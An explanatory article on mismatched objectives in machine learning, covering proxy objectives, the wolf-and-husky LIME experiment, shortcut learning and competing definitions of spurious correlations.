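# Mismatched objectives in machine learning, from learned shortcuts to competing goals

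## What a model is trained for and what its makers want

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs, called models, find patterns in data and use them to make predictions or decisions, without a person writing out each rule. To train a model, its makers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, called the objective, and an algorithm adjusts the model until that quantity is about as small (or as large) as it can get. The objective often differs from what the makers want. A hospital wants its patients to live longer, but no computer can check that thousands of times in an afternoon, so the engineers use a proxy objective, a measurable substitute that usually tracks how long patients live.

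Training objectives can cause trouble in two ways. A model can score well on a single objective by using a rule that nobody intended, like the image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Or its makers can have several objectives that conflict, as when stronger privacy for the people in the training data makes the predictions worse. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists both among the situations in which people need to understand how a model arrives at its outputs.

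### How a classifier learns

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. If the answer is one of a fixed set of classes, the model is a classifier. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a famous early classifier, the Perceptron, in 1957. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), the machine used 400 photosensors to read an image of 20 by 20 pixels and sort it into one of two classes. It multiplied each pixel's value by a coefficient and summed the results. If the sum was positive, it chose the first class; otherwise, it chose the second. Whenever the machine got an image wrong, it adjusted the coefficients a little. Each pixel value is a feature, meaning a measured property of the input, and the correct class is the label.

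The modern version works in a similar way. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, use an example from particle physics, a classifier that must tell electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector's sensors. The features are the sensor readings. The label is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton, which the physicists know because a simulator generated the examples. The model is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

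A loss is a score for how wrong one prediction is. The most obvious choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging the loss over all *n* training examples gives the training loss, or empirical risk:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [ L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ]

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example *i*, yᵢ for its label, f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction and L for the loss. A classifier that gets 30 examples wrong out of 1,000 has a zero-one training loss of 0.03. Training searches for parameters that make this average small. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the average, moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats.

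The zero-one loss does not suit this method because a slight change in a parameter usually leaves the count of errors unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. Makers therefore use a smoother loss, such as the squared difference (y − f(x))². So even in the simplest case, the computer minimises something other than what its makers would say they want. Unlike most proxies, the squared loss has been proven fairly harmless. Duarte and colleagues show that the function with the lowest expected squared loss is the average label for the given features, which for labels of 0 and 1 is the probability that the label is 1.

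A model with a low training loss may still do badly on new cases, because a flexible enough model could more or less memorise its examples, which is called overfitting. To detect it, the makers hold back some labelled data as a test set and measure the average loss on it after training. To choose between models, they should use a third portion of the data, the validation set, rather than the test set.

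Makers typically split one collection of data at random into training and test data, and they assume that all the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the cases the model is used on also come from that distribution, the test loss is a fair estimate of how the model will perform on them. A test on data from the training distribution is called in-distribution. When the data in use differ from the training data, the difference is called distribution shift, and an out-of-distribution test includes such a difference on purpose.

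The formula doesn't take into account why a feature goes with a label. Hardt and Recht trace this back to the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 drew up a table of life expectancy from the birth and death records of Breslau and used it to price annuities. Halley needed only the pattern in the records, not a theory of why people die. A classifier can go wrong because it ignores causes in the same way. In the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them might call every orange object a basketball. This rule would score well on a test set split at random from the same collection, which has no orange traffic cones. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it passes in-distribution tests but fails out-of-distribution tests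 that the intended rule would pass.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Besides accuracy, people may want a model to be safe or not to discriminate. Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the problem that such criteria are often hard to measure completely. For example, nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car ought to pass. A popular fallback is interpretability, which they define as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The idea is that if people can follow a system's reasoning, they can check whether it is sound.

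They do not think every system needs to explain itself. Software that sorts post by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding runs without doing so. An explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in practice that they trust it even though it is imperfect. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, a gap between the formal problem the makers give the learner and the real problem the makers want solved.

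Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. When a system combines several sensors to locate a missile, its estimate of the position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Similarly, the makers of a model trained on few examples or with poor sensors can estimate how much its results would vary. Incompleteness, by contrast, produces what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "some kind of unquantified bias". In their example, experts' knowledge is used to choose between candidate models, and their views bias the result by an unknown amount.

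Even a large error can be measurable. Physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, although the signal may be very rare in the real experiment. Duarte and colleagues point out that the model's probabilities are then wrong for the real data. If the signal makes up one real event in a hundred, and events of each kind otherwise look as they did in training, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.08. Anyone who knows how common the signal is in the training data and in the real data can correct this error with Bayes' theorem. No such correction exists for a consideration that was never included in the problem.

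In their conference tutorial slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) say that more data or a cleverer algorithm won't help with this gap, which they call "underspecification". The word also has a narrower technical meaning, in which several different rules satisfy the same training objective equally well. Their claim seems right as long as the new data have the same omission as the old. Once somebody thinks of the missing consideration and finds a way to measure it, however, it becomes another variable with ordinary uncertainty. Incompleteness therefore depends on what the makers have thought of and managed to write down, which is also why it is hard for them to spot.

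### A proxy that misses the goal, and goals that compete

Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations in which a problem is incomplete. Three concern scientific understanding, safety and ethics. The other two are "mismatched objectives" and "multi-objective trade-offs".

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes a mismatched objective as a proxy that leaves out part of the ultimate goal. Its example is a clinical system optimised to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 50 per cent in people who take it, but only four patients in ten keep taking it, while drug B lowers it by 35 per cent and eight in ten keep taking it. A system that compares the drugs' effects on people who take them will choose A, even though the average reduction across all patients is 20 per cent for A and 28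 per cent for B. Testing the system on more patients who take their pills would not reveal the mistake, because A does work better for those patients.

In their other example, an automotive engineer has a store of engine data and wants to build a better car. The obvious use of the data is to train a model that predicts engine failures, but even excellent predictions might give no hint of what to redesign. This mismatch is of a different sort, because the objective measures its own target perfectly well but the engineer's goal isn't prediction.

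The gap can also come from the labels. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes a clinical dataset in which only surgery confirms the diagnosis. Patients treated without surgery may have no reliable label, so the average loss only partly measures how well the model does on them. They may well be the milder cases, which makes performance on the surgical patients a poor guide to performance on the rest.

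Lipton (2016) made the argument more broadly a year before Doshi-Velez and Kim, in the first version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He argued that people demand interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, predictive performance on a test set, does not match the real consequences of using the model. Makers can calculate the usual scores for any supervised model from its predictions and the correct labels alone. If people still want an interpretation after seeing the score, Lipton infers, they presumably care about something the score leaves out. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring algorithm to serve productivity, ethics and legality, but typically cannot optimise ethics or legality directly.

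Besides incomplete proxies, Lipton's mismatch includes distribution shift, as when a shop's recommendation system faces new products and changing tastes, and models whose decisions alter the world they were meant to predict. Lipton also acknowledges that a person might simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. A request for an explanation is therefore a reason to look for a mismatch, but it does not prove that there is one.

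The two accounts differ on goals that people can write down. In the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton remarks that if real-world objectives were easy to express as mathematical functions, makers might just put them into the training objective and consider the problem solved. Doshi-Velez and Kim's category of trade-offs covers cases where this doesn't work because two well-defined goals may compete, such as privacy and prediction quality, or privacy and non-discrimination. (The second pair can conflict because checking a lender for racial discrimination generally requires knowing the applicants' race.) Even when both goals are fully specified, people may not know the exact dynamics of the trade-off and may have to decide case by case.

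These are two reasons of unequal strength. Makers can measure how much accuracy a model loses for a given amount of privacy by training it at several levels of privacy, so by Doshi-Velez and Kim's own distinction this unknown is closer to uncertainty than to incompleteness. The need to decide case by case is the stronger reason. A formula that combines two objectives has to give each a weight, and neither objective determines that weight, so the formal problem is incomplete even when both objectives are exact. It is less clear that an explanation of the model's predictions would help to fill this gap, since the makers still have to judge how much each goal matters.

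Doshi-Velez and Kim's citation for the trade-off between privacy and prediction quality is also odd. They cite Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which is about fairness. It proposes a test for discrimination and calculates how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules. It mentions privacy once, in the conclusions, where Hardt and colleagues observe that their method of adjusting a finished model needs only aggregate data and so could run under differential privacy, a guarantee that no one person's record makes much difference to the output. They do not measure any loss of accuracy from privacy. The reference may be a slip, as Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a 2010 paper by Hardt and Kunal Talwar on the geometry of differential privacy. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

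Kim and Doshi-Velez's tutorial merged the two categories on one slide, under the line "What you optimize is not what you meant to optimize". Their example is a choice between depression drugs with different side effects. The line describes a bad proxy well but is a poor description of a trade-off. The makers of the cholesterol system left out adherence, and would want to change the objective once someone pointed this out. But a hospital that gets worse diagnoses because it trained a diagnostic model under a strict privacy guarantee may have meant exactly what it optimised. In that case it has no error to correct, though it still has to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept in exchange for privacy.

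## The wolf and husky experiment

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the images, to find out whether people would notice the fault. They had devised LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier, and needed a classifier with a known weakness to test it.

### A classifier made to fail

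Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand, so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and used the outputs of one of its early layers as features. They then trained a logistic regression on these features. It computes a weighted sum of the features and converts that sum into a probability.

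In the 20 photographs, snow predicts the label perfectly, so a rule about snow would make no more training errors than a rule about the animals. Ribeiro and colleagues then tried the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Ribeiro and colleagues used an Inception network only to turn photographs into features, and nobody trained it to tell wolves from huskies. Yet people often retell the experiment as the story of a deep network that learned about snow by accident. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), for instance, describes it as "an Inception-V3 model's reliance on the snow background", although the paper that Ribeiro and colleagues cite for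 Inception describes the original 2015 design, not version 3. Ribeiro and colleagues may have encouraged this retelling by writing at one point that students mentioned snow as something "the neural network was using".

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the photographs to produce a shortcut. Their experiment could test whether people would spot it, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces shortcuts.

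### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a post hoc explanation method, meaning that it is separate from the trained model and explains the model's predictions afterwards. It produces attributions, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the prediction. LIME is model-agnostic because it only has to feed inputs to the model and read the outputs, so it works on a logistic regression as well as on a deep network. It is local because it describes how the model behaves around one input.

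LIME first divides a photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, known as superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed the standard software in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* and got an average of about 60 patches per photograph. The software then makes altered copies of the photograph, 1,000 by default. In each copy, it randomly leaves each patch alone or paints over it, with equal probability. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability the model assigns to the class in question, such as "wolf".

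Copies that resemble the original count for more. With the default settings, a copy with a quarter of its patches hidden has a weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 if half the patches are hidden and to 0.14 if three-quarters are. Finally, the software fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of visible patches. This linear model, *g*, is the explanation. In the original version of LIME, it is the one that minimises

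Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies, where z is a copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in it, f(z) is the classifier's output, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite if *g* uses more than K patches and zero otherwise, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Checking every set of K patches would take too long, so they select the patches with an approximate method, the lasso, and then calculate their weights by least squares. By default, the software uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks the weights slightly rather than limiting their number. The squared loss in the formula is like the one used to train classifiers, but the target is the classifier's own output. A good fit therefore means that *g* imitates the classifier near this photograph,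 whether or not the classifier is right.

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, snow and animal, and the classifier gives the outputs below. The probabilities are invented, and the weights come from LIME's default formula.

| Snow | Animal | Probability of "wolf" | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.95 | 1 |
| visible | hidden | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| hidden | visible | 0.15 | 0.50 |
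| hidden | hidden | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

The copy with both patches hidden barely affects the fit, so the best linear model matches the other three almost exactly. It starts from 0.10 and adds 0.80 if the snow is visible and 0.05 if the animal is visible. With K set to 1, the explanation would include only the snow. If all four copies counted equally, a patch's weight would be the average output with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden, which is 0.75 for the snow and 0 for the animal.

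Ribeiro and colleagues tested how faithful such explanations are to the classifier. They used text classifiers simple enough for them to list the words that mattered to each prediction, at most ten. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these words.

Garreau and Mardaoui calculated the weights LIME gives to image patches for a simple detector that responds only when the whole of a given shape is visible. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch correctly gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape extends over *p* patches, each of them gets roughly 1/2^(p−1), because showing one patch makes a difference only when the rest of the shape is visible too. With five patches, that is about 0.06 each. The same formula applies to a classifier that needs just one of *p* snowy patches to be visible, if all the patches count equally, since hiding one rarely matters while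 others are in view. Snow in the background usually covers many patches, so each may get a small weight even if the classifier relies on nothing else.

LIME cannot explain some rules. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is a property of the whole picture, so no list of visible and hidden patches can express it.

### What the students noticed

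The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people familiar with spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the data but not where the model is meant to work. Each student saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf.

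The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent, and the majority decided.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

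Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, but the rise from 12 to 25 students naming snow is too large to attribute to chance. Only two students did not name snow at the end, so at most two can have dropped the idea, in which case 15 must have picked it up. If each change were a coin flip, a split that uneven would occur about once in 400 tries. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker, because it is a net change of seven students, and 17 of the 27 had not trusted the classifier to begin with.

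It is harder to say how much of the change was due to LIME, because no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Nearly half the students had spotted the snow on the first look, and others might have spotted it on a second, especially after being asked how the algorithm worked. The ten photographs also made the task fairly easy. Snow accounted for every prediction, and the two errors were the cases that distinguish a rule based on snow from one based on the animal. A test set with the same pattern as the training photographs would have contained no such errors. Still, the students who named snow at first had all suggested other patterns too, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that students were much more certain that snow was decisive after seeing the explanations. This suggests that the explanations contributed to the change.

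The students also did not see explanations of a reliable classifier. They might have lost trust in that one too, which would mean that the explanations made them more suspicious without helping them tell good classifiers from bad ones. A later study by Adebayo and colleagues, which tested whether people can detect such faults, included a condition in which participants saw only predictions. The wolf and husky experiment was also limited to snow, which is easy to see and name.

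### A fault that nobody planted

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a classifier with a fault they had not introduced. They trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from the 20 newsgroups dataset, a collection of internet discussion group posts that researchers often use to test text classifiers. The classifier labelled 94.0 per cent of the test posts correctly.

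LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers would not have solved the problem, because the classifier would then have relied on the names of frequent posters.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to see how well the classifier could do without such clues. They also removed by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts, then trained a cleaned version of the classifier.

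| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get about 50 per cent of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little useful outside the newsgroups. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have picked the worse one. But the features that Ribeiro and colleagues removed can't explain the whole drop, because the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on the web pages. Some bad features may have remained, and people probably write web pages differently from newsgroup posts.

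Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without training in machine learning could tell which classifier was better. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each worker saw up to six documents, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier with every explanation method tested, and they did best with LIME.

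In another experiment, workers looked at explanations of the original classifier and marked words that it should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. When the software chose a varied set of posts to show, the rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed.

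These results seem more persuasive than the students' answers because experts had missed the fault. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. They also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data and still missed the problem. But anyone who sees a word like "Host" in a list can easily tell that it is irrelevant to religion, whereas people often need to interpret a patch of an image to say what it contains and why it might matter.

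### The colour of a hidden patch

For images, the explanation also depends on how the software hides a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues describe hidden patches as "grayed out", but the standard software fills each patch with its own average colour by default. According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), this may defeat the purpose of hiding it for some images. Snow is a likely case, since a patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks much like snow.

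Garreau and Mardaoui give a formula that makes the problem precise. If a classifier simply multiplies each pixel's value by a coefficient and adds up the results, LIME's weight for a patch is the sum, over the pixels in it, of

coefficient × (pixel's value − value of the replacement colour)

Suppose a snowy patch has 100 pixels with an average brightness of 0.95, and the classifier has a coefficient of 0.01 for every pixel. If the software paints hidden patches black (a value of 0), this patch's weight is 0.95. If it fills them with their average colour instead, the pixels' differences from that average cancel out and the weight is 0, even though the same classifier depends just as much on the brightness of the snow.

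However, painting snow in its average colour can make it seem unimportant when it matters, but is unlikely to make it seem important when it doesn't. If Ribeiro and colleagues hid patches this way, their explanations probably understated the role of the snow. They also had evidence that did not depend on LIME. They had chosen the training photographs to produce the fault, and had seen the predictions follow the snow in 60 others.

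Using one fixed colour for every patch does not remove the problem. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* points out that this works only if none of the model's classes is biased towards that colour. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight ways of choosing the colour, including black and several kinds of average, on a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of them.

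Painted patches also make the copies look unrealistic. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models*, therefore proposed a version of LIME in which a second network fills each hole with plausible scenery, which is called inpainting. Lindl and colleagues use a newer inpainting network and enlarge the hole by a few pixels, so that the network can't reconstruct the hidden object from traces left at the edge. With these changes, LIME did pick out the plaster. Lindl and colleagues also compared the methods on 100 photographs, using a score that favours explanations when the model still recognises the class from a small crop around the important patches. Inpainting did somewhat better than ordinary LIME (−1.82 against −1.63 on average, where lower is better), but it took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4, and its rankings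 of the patches varied slightly more from run to run. It would probably help less with the wolf photographs, because the network would tend to fill a hole in the snow with more snow.

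## What makes a learned rule a shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues could call snow the wrong feature because they had built the fault into the model themselves. Usually nobody has done this, so people inspecting a model need another way to decide which of its rules are faults. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify rules by which tests they pass.

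### Four nested sets of rules

Most possible decision rules are useless. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also pass an in-distribution test. The rules that pass include both shortcuts and the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change in ways that defeat the shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with simple images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left corner and moons only in the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on these images classified new ones correctly as long as the shapes were in their usual corners. When position no longer depended on shape, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' position instead of their shape.

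A rule that labels an image "star" whenever it contains a white pixel doesn't fit the training data, because moons have white pixels too. A rule that memorises the training images fits them but fails on new ones. Three rules fit the training data and also pass the in-distribution test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. More images of the same kind could not distinguish these three. Varying the size of the objects would make the pixel-counting rule fail but not the position rule, so passing one out-of-distribution test rules out only the shortcuts that depend on what that test changes.

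The sets are less clear-cut in practice, because the better rule may score lower on the test. The cleaned newsgroup classifier did worse than the original on the test posts but better on new web pages. "Passing" a test therefore has to mean scoring well enough, and developers who pick the highest-scoring rule may pick the shortcut.

### Three definitions of a spurious correlation

A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. In statistics, the word normally means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it did not generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was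 not one a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

The loosest definition is purely statistical. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, call a label y and an attribute a spuriously correlated if, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

In words, knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. If half the images in the example above show stars, the probability of a star is 0.5. It rises to 1 when the object is in the top right corner, but also when the object has the outline of a star. The formula therefore applies to both the shortcut and the intended feature, as well as every other feature that helps predict the label.

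Ravuru and Srivastava supplement the formula with two steps that separate shortcuts from intended features, which the formula cannot do alone. They first ask a language model for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. Later, they drop patterns that occur in too large a share of a class's examples, reasoning that these are probably part of what defines the class. The second step, which they describe as optional, would fail on the wolf photographs. Every wolf in the training set had snow behind it, so the filter would treat snow as part of the definition of a wolf and drop it.

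Causal definitions depend on why a feature and a label are correlated. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a correlation as spurious if it is a coincidence or the product of some third variable. Its formal definition also requires the feature to be "non-predictive" of the label. Since the feature does predict the label in the training data, this must refer to some wider population, which the definition doesn't specify. Adebayo and colleagues require that the feature have no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data. In their example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. They add that deciding whether a feature is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject.

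The direction of causation matters when defining a spurious feature. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, not the other way round, so if only causes of the label were acceptable, a radiologist's best evidence would be spurious. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of test images, avoids this by requiring that a spurious feature neither cause the class nor result from it. Even so, a causal definition classifies as spurious some features that work well. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't affect the tides, but a model that used it to predict them might do fairly well, and would continue to.

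In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues call a correlation spurious if they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with 80 per cent of the cows on green pasture in one and 90 per cent in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs between them, while the appearance of the cows does not. Shuffling the photographs before splitting them into training and test sets hides this difference, because both sets then contain the same mixture of countries.

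Their numerical example has a quantity Y to predict, a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The training data come from two settings, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table shows the coefficients that best predict Y in each setting. The last column applies the same formulas to a new setting with much less noise.

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | σ² = 0.1 |
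|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.09 |

The rule that uses X₁ alone is the only one that stays the same in every setting. But a model trained on equal amounts of data from the two training settings would give X₂ a coefficient of 0.94 and X₁ a coefficient of 0.06. The model's mean squared error in training would be 0.94, against 15 for the stable rule, so someone who saw only the training settings would have good reason to prefer the model's unstable rule. In the new setting, the model's error would be 0.88, against 0.10 for the stable rule.

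X₂ also shows that the definitions conflict. Arjovsky and colleagues count it as spurious because its link to Y varies, but *Spawrious* would not, because Y causes it. Many useful features are also effects of what they help predict. Suppose 90 per cent of people with a disease have a certain symptom, and 10 per cent of other people do. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 0.9 probability of having the disease. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, that probability is 0.5. A doctor would still look for the symptom, even though its link to the disease differs between the two clinics.

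Developers can measure stability if the spurious links vary between the training settings. Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on stability, which searches for features for which the same classifier is best in every setting. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method depends on this variation. If 90 per cent of the cows stood on grass in both countries, grass would look as stable as the shape of the cow. Stability in the training data is a useful clue to which rules will last, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work well elsewhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which the method prefers a stable rule that works worse in new settings.

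### Hard cases

A grassy background is evidence that an animal is a cow. Suppose the animal is too blurred to identify, cows and camels are equally common, and 80 per cent of the cows but only 10 per cent of the camels stand on grass. Seeing grass then raises the probability of a cow from 0.5 to 0.89, so ignoring the background would be a mistake. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also use context, and react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that their judgements suffer much less than those of neural networks when the context is missing. Neural networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals on it "a herd of grazing sheep".

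*Spawrious* therefore treats a feature as harmful only when it is enough to trigger a prediction without the object being there. This criterion seems sensible. Relying on the grass may be a good rule when the animal is unclear, but it is a shortcut when the model uses the grass instead of a clearly visible animal. Because both rules use the same feature, a list of forbidden features couldn't distinguish them.

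What counts as background also depends on the labels available. Bell and Wang describe a photograph of a person holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its label is "tench". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so a model is supposed to use only the fish to classify the picture. With a different list of classes, the model might have been supposed to identify the person instead.

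Texture is harder to dismiss as a shortcut, because an animal's coat is part of the animal. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. On their account, the network's mistake is to treat texture as the whole definition and ignore shape, rather than to use texture at all. However, ordinary photographs hardly ever contain such mismatches, so a rule based on texture may work perfectly well on them. The case against the rule rests largely on how people see. Geirhos and colleagues concede that makers do not always want their models to copy people, for instance in medicine, where they may hope to do better. Bell and Wang add that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies, so there may be no single human rule to copy. Texture is a shortcut if a model's makers need it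 to recognise drawings or statues, but arguably not otherwise.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person but changes a classifier's prediction. Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers are vulnerable to these changes because they rely on faint patterns that do predict the label. They call such patterns useful but not robust. For images x with labels y of −1 or +1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly positive, and robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image.

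To test this, they altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. Yet a new classifier trained on it correctly classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary, correctly labelled test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Training on the original images gave 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10. In a stricter version, they gave all the images of one class the same wrong label, so that a classifier that learned the visible shapes would give wrong answers on the test. The new classifier still got 43.7 per cent right.

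These patterns hold in new images, so they are not accidents of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues call the phenomenon "human" because a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. The patterns count as a shortcut only because people want a rule that ignores changes they can't see.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that the patterns are useful only for one way of learning. They used several methods to train networks on images that contained only these patterns. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small pictures, networks that learned from labels reached 65 per cent of the performance of networks trained on natural images. With contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to represent altered copies of an image similarly, the figure was 7 per cent. For images made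 from robust features, the figures were 88 and 78 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to a learning method. The results show that the patterns carry much less information than shapes do, but they don't refute the claim that the patterns predict labels. The patterns also don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some that instead exploit blind spots of one particular trained model, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged.

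A feature can also be predictive and stable but forbidden. Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants by their CVs, and it gave men better ratings. It had learned from earlier hiring decisions, and according to Geirhos and colleagues, removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model inferred their sex from clues such as the names of women's colleges. If sex influenced the earlier decisions, it helped produce the labels, so it would not be spurious under a causal definition. The link would also be stable if recruiters kept deciding the same way.

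Bell and Wang discuss a similar case in software that detects abusive comments. Minorities are frequent targets of online abuse, so a mention of a minority group does predict abuse. But a classifier that uses this link will also penalise harmless comments that mention the group. Some papers in their review define spurious correlations by the harm they cause, and that definition would cover both cases.

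It may be clearer not to call the hiring tool's rule a shortcut. A model that predicts what past recruiters would have decided is meeting its training objective. The fault is in the labels, which are a poor proxy for how well someone would do the job, and no test that used the same kind of labels would reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues attribute only some unfair decisions to shortcuts.

### The eye of the beholder

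Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and Bell and Wang say much the same about spuriousness. For example, nothing in the training images of stars and moons favours shape over position. If someone wanted to sort the pictures by corner, the network's rule would be the intended one, and sorting by shape would be the shortcut.

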